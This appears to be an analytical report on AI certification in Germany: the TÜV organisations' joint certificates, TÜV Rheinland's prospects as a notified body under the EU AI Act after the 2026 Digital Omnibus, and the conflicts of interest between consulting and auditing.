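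The TÜV organisations' first joint certification programme for AI is running slightly late. In September 2026 TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI* promised it for the end of the year. When the heads of the TÜV organisations presented it in Berlin on 26 November, the start of regular operation had become 2027, according to TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, describes three certificates, which customers can choose independently of one another:

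- **AI Core Check** covers basic quality and safety requirements for AI systems outside the high-risk area.
- **AI Risk Coverage** deals with the risks of a particular use. Assessors study documents and visit the site to check how the provider limits those risks.
- **AI Assurance** adds tests of selected properties of the system, such as how well it copes with unexpected inputs.

The certificates differ so much that "TÜV-certified AI" on a brochure would mean little without the name of the certificate. As Hesse describes them, only AI Assurance clearly involves testing how the system behaves.

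The three partners in the pilot were the software company Phnx Alpha, the Baden-Württemberg police and CoPilot Pflege, which works in nursing care. TÜV-Verband calls the pilot successful, which could mean that the systems passed or only that the procedure worked. Hesse reports no results for any of the three and notes that the experience has yet to be used in the final criteria. Without final criteria and pass marks, an outsider cannot judge how hard any of the certificates will be to obtain.

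Common criteria help where clients choose and pay their certifier, because they leave the TÜV companies less room to compete on leniency. The companies could still differ in how strictly they apply the criteria.

The association cites a survey of 1,009 people aged 16 and over by the polling institute forsa as evidence that people want such certificates. In the survey, 73 percent considered voluntary certificates and quality seals from independent bodies important. Asked whom they would trust most with safety checks, 55 percent chose independent testing organisations and 6 percent chose the manufacturers. However, the association's members will be selling the certificates, and respondents could approve of a seal without having to pay for it. The survey is better evidence that the public distrusts manufacturers than that companies will pay for an assessment.

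In TÜV-Verband's *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, the lab and the association also call for independent tests of the most advanced AI models and a binding international safety framework. The TÜV companies would be obvious candidates to carry out some of those tests. That is no reason to reject the proposal, but legislators would benefit from hearing from people who don't sell testing services.

### What would the certificates prove about a camera?

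A hypothetical company makes a windscreen camera that recognises pedestrians and triggers the brakes if the driver does not react. AI Core Check would probably be the wrong choice for the camera, because a mistake can kill someone, but it might suit the chatbot on the company's website. The other certificates would establish quite different things.

| Certificate | About the company | About its process | About the camera |
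|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | It has assigned responsibility for AI and assesses risks and effects on people | It has general rules for data, development and monitoring, and auditors found them in use | Nothing directly |
| ISO/PAS 8800, for management processes | Little beyond the development department | Developers have to collect safety evidence from data, training, tests and operation | Nothing directly, though auditors may have sampled its files |
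| AI Risk Coverage | Little | The maker has measures to limit the risks of this use | Documents and a site visit support the maker's account of those measures |
| AI Assurance | Little | As for AI Risk Coverage | The tested version showed certain properties under the test conditions |

Even a good test result supports only a narrow claim. Suppose testers put the camera through 3,000 independent night-time encounters with pedestrians and it recognises every one. A rule of thumb for trials without a failure is to divide three by the number of trials, so the testers can be 95 percent confident that the camera misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 1,000. That would be a poor guarantee for an emergency brake. To show a rate below 1 in a million, they would need about three million encounters without a miss, which is one reason assessors also want evidence about the data and the development process.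 The figure also holds only for encounters like the ones in the test, so a test on dry roads doesn't show how well the camera works in snow.

None of these certificates would establish that the camera works in a particular car, with a different windscreen and different brakes. They would not cover the next version either. If the company retrains the network to recognise scooters, it may become worse at recognising children, so somebody has to decide which tests to repeat. Only accident data could show whether cars with the camera hit fewer pedestrians. The car would still need type approval. TÜV Rheinland thinks evidence under ISO/PAS 8800 may be relevant to that and to product liability cases. If the company showed its auditors records of one network and shipped another, as PIP did with its gel, all four certificates could be worthless.

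### Training the people whose companies it certifies

TÜV Rheinland also earns money by teaching companies about AI. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Nachfrage nach KI-Weiterbildung steigt* (2025), its academy offered about 50 AI courses in November 2025, up from about 20 in 2024, and about 1,000 people had attended that year. Courses on compliance and applying the EU AI Act were among the most popular. The annual report's much higher figure of 22,576 completed AI courses presumably consists mostly of training for the group's own staff. Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, lists the group's consulting arm, TÜV Rheinland Consulting GmbH, as a consultancy.

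An auditor might go easy on a management system that colleagues helped to build, or a client might expect a certificate in return for booking courses. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard accreditation bodies use to assess management-system certifiers, covers both risks. The certifier may not help a client set up or maintain its management system. If a related company has done so, the recognised safeguard is for the certifier to wait at least two years before certifying that system. Auditors who have advised a client may not audit that client for two years. The certifier also may not suggest that certification will be easier, faster or cheaper for clients who use a particular consultancy.

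Training is allowed as long as it stays generic. A trainer may explain what an AI impact assessment contains but may not do the client's assessment for them. This rule is easier to follow in an open seminar with participants from many companies than in the in-house courses TÜV Rheinland also sells, where participants are likely to ask about their own systems.

The Tokyo seminar in February kept consulting separate from certification. A consultant from an outside firm, SOMPO Risk Management, explained how to set up an AI management system, and a TÜV Rheinland manager spoke about the value of certification. However, the keynote speaker was the head of ISMS-AC, which had accredited the host three weeks earlier, and the audience of about 65 included key customers. A customer could easily have taken the keynote for an endorsement, though accreditation bodies have good reasons to explain a new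 standard and there is no sign that the talk influenced any decision.

These rules also apply only to accredited certification. When a group company issues a certificate outside its accredited scope, no accreditation body checks how it separated training from auditing, so the client has to rely on the company's own policy.

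## Can TÜV Rheinland approve high-risk AI under the EU AI Act?

TÜV Rheinland apparently cannot yet approve high-risk AI under the EU AI Act, with a possible exception for AI in medical devices. The Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as programs that screen job applicants. These systems generally need a conformity assessment before they go on sale, but only some of the assessments need a notified body. TÜV Rheinland does not appear to have announced that it has been designated as a notified body under the Act or has applied to become one.

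TÜV Rheinland usually publicises its designations. On 2 February, TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced that one of its companies, InterCert, had become a notified body under the EU's Battery Regulation. For AI, the company's *Artificial Intelligence for Products* advertises "Third-party Notified Body assessment" of high-risk systems but gives no AI Act designation or number. A customer could easily conclude that the company is already designated. Some unofficial websites list it as an AI Act notified body, but those listings are not evidence of designation. According to the European Commission's *Article 35*, the Commission must keep a public list of AI Act notified bodies, which clients can check.

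In the meantime, the group sells services that help companies prepare for the Act. TÜV Rheinland Consulting's *The EU AI Act and its impact* describes an "AI Fitness Check" in which consultants list a client's AI systems, rate their risks, compare them with the Act and plan how to close any gaps. The consultancy also helps clients set up governance rules, trains their staff and conducts internal audits. None of these services gives a product access to the market. TÜV SÜD states that its own voluntary AI certificate does not entitle a manufacturer to affix the CE mark, and that designation procedures are still under way.

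### When does the Act require a notified body?

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These are delays of 16 and 12 months, respectively.

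If at least one unit of a model is already on the market by then, the model is generally exempt from the requirements until its design changes significantly. A manufacturer could sell one unit in July 2028 and keep selling the same model without an AI Act assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

For new systems, the assessment procedure depends on why the Act treats them as high-risk. If a program ranks job applicants by their CVs, its provider, the company that markets it under its own name, assesses it alone through a procedure called internal control. The provider checks its own quality system and technical documentation against the Act and confirms that development and monitoring match the documents. It then declares conformity and applies the CE marking. TÜV Rheinland could not approve this program under the Act even with every available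 designation, though it could sell the provider a voluntary certificate. Except for biometrics, the same applies to the other uses in Annex III, including education and critical infrastructure.

For a system that recognises faces in a stadium crowd, the assessment route depends on harmonised standards. These are European standards that the Commission has accepted for a particular law, and a company that follows them is presumed to meet the requirements they cover. A provider that fully applies such standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, can choose between internal control and a notified body. Otherwise it must use a notified body. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) described the standards as still pending, and this delay brings notified bodies more work. However, a public market surveillance authority, not a private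 notified body, assesses systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities, which are among the most likely buyers.

The notified body's procedure under Annex VII of the Act covers much more than a management-system audit. The body assesses the provider's quality management system and examines the technical documentation, with access to the training and test data where it needs them. If the body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it carries out its own. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model. After issuing a certificate, it continues to audit the quality management system.

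An AI component in a medical device goes through the assessment procedure in medical device law. An infusion pump, for example, already needs a notified body. If the pump contains an AI system that stops the flow when a dose looks dangerous, the same body checks that system against the AI Act as part of the device assessment. This route suits TÜV Rheinland best because it already assesses medical devices.

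### What product procedures can miss

Jacobs and colleagues, who work for the accreditation body DAkkS but wrote in their own names, criticise this reliance on product law. AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk only if the product law requires an outside assessment, and legislators mostly wrote those laws without AI in mind. A product that was safe enough for its maker to assess alone can therefore stay outside the high-risk rules even if AI makes it more dangerous. The TÜV-Verband made a similar objection to the draft Act in 2021.

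Custom-made medical devices are the authors' most worrying example. Software that informs life-or-death treatment decisions can fall into the highest device class, but if it is made for one patient and is not an implant, the device law does not require a notified body. None of the AI Act's high-risk requirements then apply, which the authors think legislators probably did not intend.

They also doubt that the procedures suit AI. Under some product laws, a notified body examines a specimen of the design and the manufacturer then ensures that production matches it. This is reasonable for a gas valve, but an AI system that continues to learn after sale can come to differ from the specimen, and a one-off examination reveals little about whether its maker would notice. They want assessors to examine both the system and the organisation behind it, and to keep checking them.

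The Omnibus has largely met this objection. The Commission's proposal added an assessment of the quality system but dropped the provisions on examining the AI system's documentation and testing it, so in some cases a notified body could have approved the organisation without looking closely at its AI. The final Article 43(3) requires both the quality-system assessment and the examination of the AI system, plus continuing surveillance. For many of TÜV Rheinland's medical clients the difference may be small, since the most common device procedure already combines a quality-system audit with a review of technical documents.

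The criticism of the classification rules still stands, and the Omnibus has in one respect narrowed the high-risk category further. According to its preamble, the old definition of a safety component risked covering too many AI systems. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Commission must also specify by August 2027 where a product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, so that some requirements can be limited. Both changes could reduce the work for notified bodies.

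### What the Omnibus offers existing notified bodies

The most immediate benefit is a temporary power to assess AI in certain products without a separate AI Act designation. Article 43(3) gives this power to bodies designated under the product laws in Section A, one of two sections in the Act's Annex I. For products covered by Section A, such as medical devices, the AI Act's requirements apply directly and form part of the product assessment. The body's authority must already have checked that it meets four of the Act's rules for notified bodies. These require independence from the provider, no involvement in design or consultancy, professional competence, and enough staff who understand AI and data.

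It is unclear whether TÜV Rheinland's Nuremberg company meets this condition. Its medical-device designation dates from 2019, five years before the AI Act, so the authorities could not have checked the company against the Act then. A later reassessment may have covered the same points. The rule on consultancy is also relevant because the group sells AI Act advice, although through a separate company.

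The power may also expire before anyone needs it. According to the preamble, it lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, and existing notified bodies must apply for an AI Act designation by 28 January 2028. Compulsory assessments of AI in these products begin about six months later. Article 43(3) itself sets only the deadline for applying, so a body with a pending application might argue that it could continue, but a manufacturer planning a launch for late 2028 would be unwise to rely on that argument.

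Getting the permanent designation should become easier. Article 28(8) lets a body seek designation under a product law and the AI Act together, through a single application and a unified assessment. A body with several Section A designations needs to apply only once for the AI Act. The joint procedure is available only where the product law also provides for it, so its benefit is limited until legislators adapt those laws. Article 29(4) lets a body reuse documents and certificates from its existing designations, so it need not prove again, for example, that it has a working complaints procedure.

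A designation will still cover only certain kinds of AI. The Omnibus introduced codes to specify them, with separate codes for each product law, for biometrics and for technologies such as image processing and generative AI. A body could therefore be authorised to assess an image-recognition system in a scanner but not a chatbot that advises patients.

The Omnibus also repeats a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of connected digital products. Under Article 42(3), a high-risk AI system that meets the relevant conditions of that law counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. This could save duplicate work on some products, but it doesn't cover training data or accuracy, and it doesn't help with medical devices, which the Cyber Resilience Act excludes.

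### Which of TÜV Rheinland's designations help?

Notified bodies hoping to use their existing designations lost the most when the Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B. Under Section B, the AI Act applies only in small part, and the AI requirements have to come from the product law itself. Eleven laws remain in Section A, covering toys, recreational craft, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, protective equipment, cableways, gas appliances, medical devices and in vitro diagnostics.

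| TÜV Rheinland designation | Position under the AI Act | Help with assessing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices (Nuremberg and Italy) | Section A | Possible temporary power, and support for an application |
| In vitro diagnostics (Nuremberg) | Section A | The same |
| Machinery | Section B since July 2026 | None under the AI Act, but a role under machinery law |
| Batteries (InterCert) | Not listed | None |

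TÜV Rheinland's machinery designation may still bring it AI work. The Commission has to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. A machinery notified body would then check compliance with them under that regulation and would not need an AI Act designation. So the move to Section B removes TÜV Rheinland's shortcut to AI Act status, but it probably won't lose the company many customers.

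None of these designations covers face recognition or other biometric systems outside regulated products. A TÜV Rheinland company would need an AI Act designation with the right code to approve those systems. A designation for the Nuremberg company would not extend to the Italian one.

### Who would designate it in Germany?

In July 2026 the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, cleared the way for KI-MIG, Germany's law implementing the AI Act. According to TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*, the federal government and the states agreed to concentrate market surveillance, the checking of AI already on sale, at the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications and energy networks. Established sector authorities keep their roles. TÜV-Verband wanted the federal government and the states to conclude the necessary administrative agreement straight after the summer break and to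 give the regulator enough staff and equipment.

Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*, written before the law passed, explains that the existing notifying authorities would also designate notified bodies under the AI Act in their own fields, unless the legislature decided otherwise. The Bundesnetzagentur is the notifying authority for radio equipment. For medical devices, the Nuremberg company would presumably apply to the ZLG, which it already knows. The Omnibus supports this arrangement by making the product-law authority responsible for the single application unless a member state chooses another. Biometric systems have no product law that assigns them an authority, so the existing arrangement doesn't determine who handles them.

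TÜV Rheinland registered its lobbying on the law in March 2026. Lobbyregister's *Anpassung des KI-Marktüberwachungs- und Innovationsförderungsgesetz (KI-MIG)* (2026) gives the aim as legal and planning certainty for notified bodies, including on the criteria for accreditation and notification. Planning certainty matters to a certifier because it has to hire AI specialists well before it can earn fees from their assessments.

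### DEKRA's head start in biometrics

DEKRA, a German competitor of TÜV Rheinland, obtained a Dutch accreditation for biometric AI in 2026. This is a step towards assessing the stadium system, because it confirms competence in the main field where the Act itself can require a notified body. It does not yet allow DEKRA to issue certificates under the Act. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 29*, the body next applies to the notifying authority of its member state. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the notification includes an accreditation certificate, and two months if it relies on other evidence.

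TÜV Rheinland Japan's accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 is not comparable. Jacobs and colleagues note that the general standard for management-system auditors does not establish competence to assess technical systems. For the Annex VII procedure, European accreditation bodies prefer the standard for certifiers of products, processes and services.

DEKRA could gain little from its lead. Once harmonised standards are available, biometric providers who apply these standards in full can assess their own systems, and many will probably choose to. Medical devices offer a steadier market because most of those with high-risk AI need a notified body whether or not such standards exist.

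### Should more AI need an outside assessment?

TÜV Rheinland has lobbied for independent testing under the AI Act since at least June 2024. According to Lobbyregister's *Auslegung und Anpassung der Durchführungsbestimmungen zum EU AI Act* (2024), it wanted a high level of protection and for existing notifications under product law to cover AI without a second notification. Lobbyregister's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026) also includes a call for workable designation procedures and a warning that simplification must not weaken safety or fundamental rights. It mentions the TÜV-Verband's campaign for clear rules on testing general-purpose AI models.

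TÜV Rheinland got part of what it wanted. The single application reduces duplication, but notified bodies still eventually need an AI Act designation. It is unclear whether the company's lobbying made a difference. It registered its work on the Omnibus on 18 June 2026, less than three weeks before the date of the final regulation, when presumably little was left to negotiate, but it may have shared its views earlier.

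The safety argument for outside assessment is serious. A provider that has spent years on a product may not look hard for faults that would delay its launch. Outsiders may also question assumptions that the developers have stopped noticing. The TÜV-Verband uses similar reasoning to call for independent tests of the most advanced AI models. The Commission supervises general-purpose models under the Act, and no notified body has to approve them.

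Certifiers also gain customers when the law makes assessments compulsory. The group's consultancy already uses the Act to sell its services. On its website, it urges companies to "act now to avoid high penalties" and gives August 2026 as the start of full application. The Omnibus has since postponed that date for high-risk systems.

There are also good reasons to let providers assess themselves. They know their systems better than a visiting auditor, and they can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, so a queue at the notified body could delay improvements to software that changes every few weeks. The Act's preamble also supports limiting outside assessment at first, because certifiers have experience mainly with product safety and systems such as recruitment software pose different risks.

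Notified bodies' capacity is a problem even under the present rules. RAPS reported in October 2025 that Team-NB feared a shortage of notified bodies would weaken enforcement of the AI Act and delay new products. Notified bodies can use this warning to argue for faster designation, but it is also a reason not to send them many more systems to assess soon.

Self-assessment seems most defensible where users would quickly notice a failure and could switch to another product. It is harder to defend for recruitment software, because a rejected applicant rarely learns how the program ranked the CVs, and the employer who bought it may be quite happy with the results. An outside assessor with access to the data would have a better chance of finding unfair treatment, provided there were agreed tests for it. The Act leaves the assessment of recruitment software entirely to the provider.

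The Omnibus changes who chooses the outside assessor in a few cases. The Commission's AI Office now supervises certain systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. If such a system must have an outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body. The provider still pays the notified body directly but cannot choose a lenient one, and the Commission can withdraw the work if the body does it badly.
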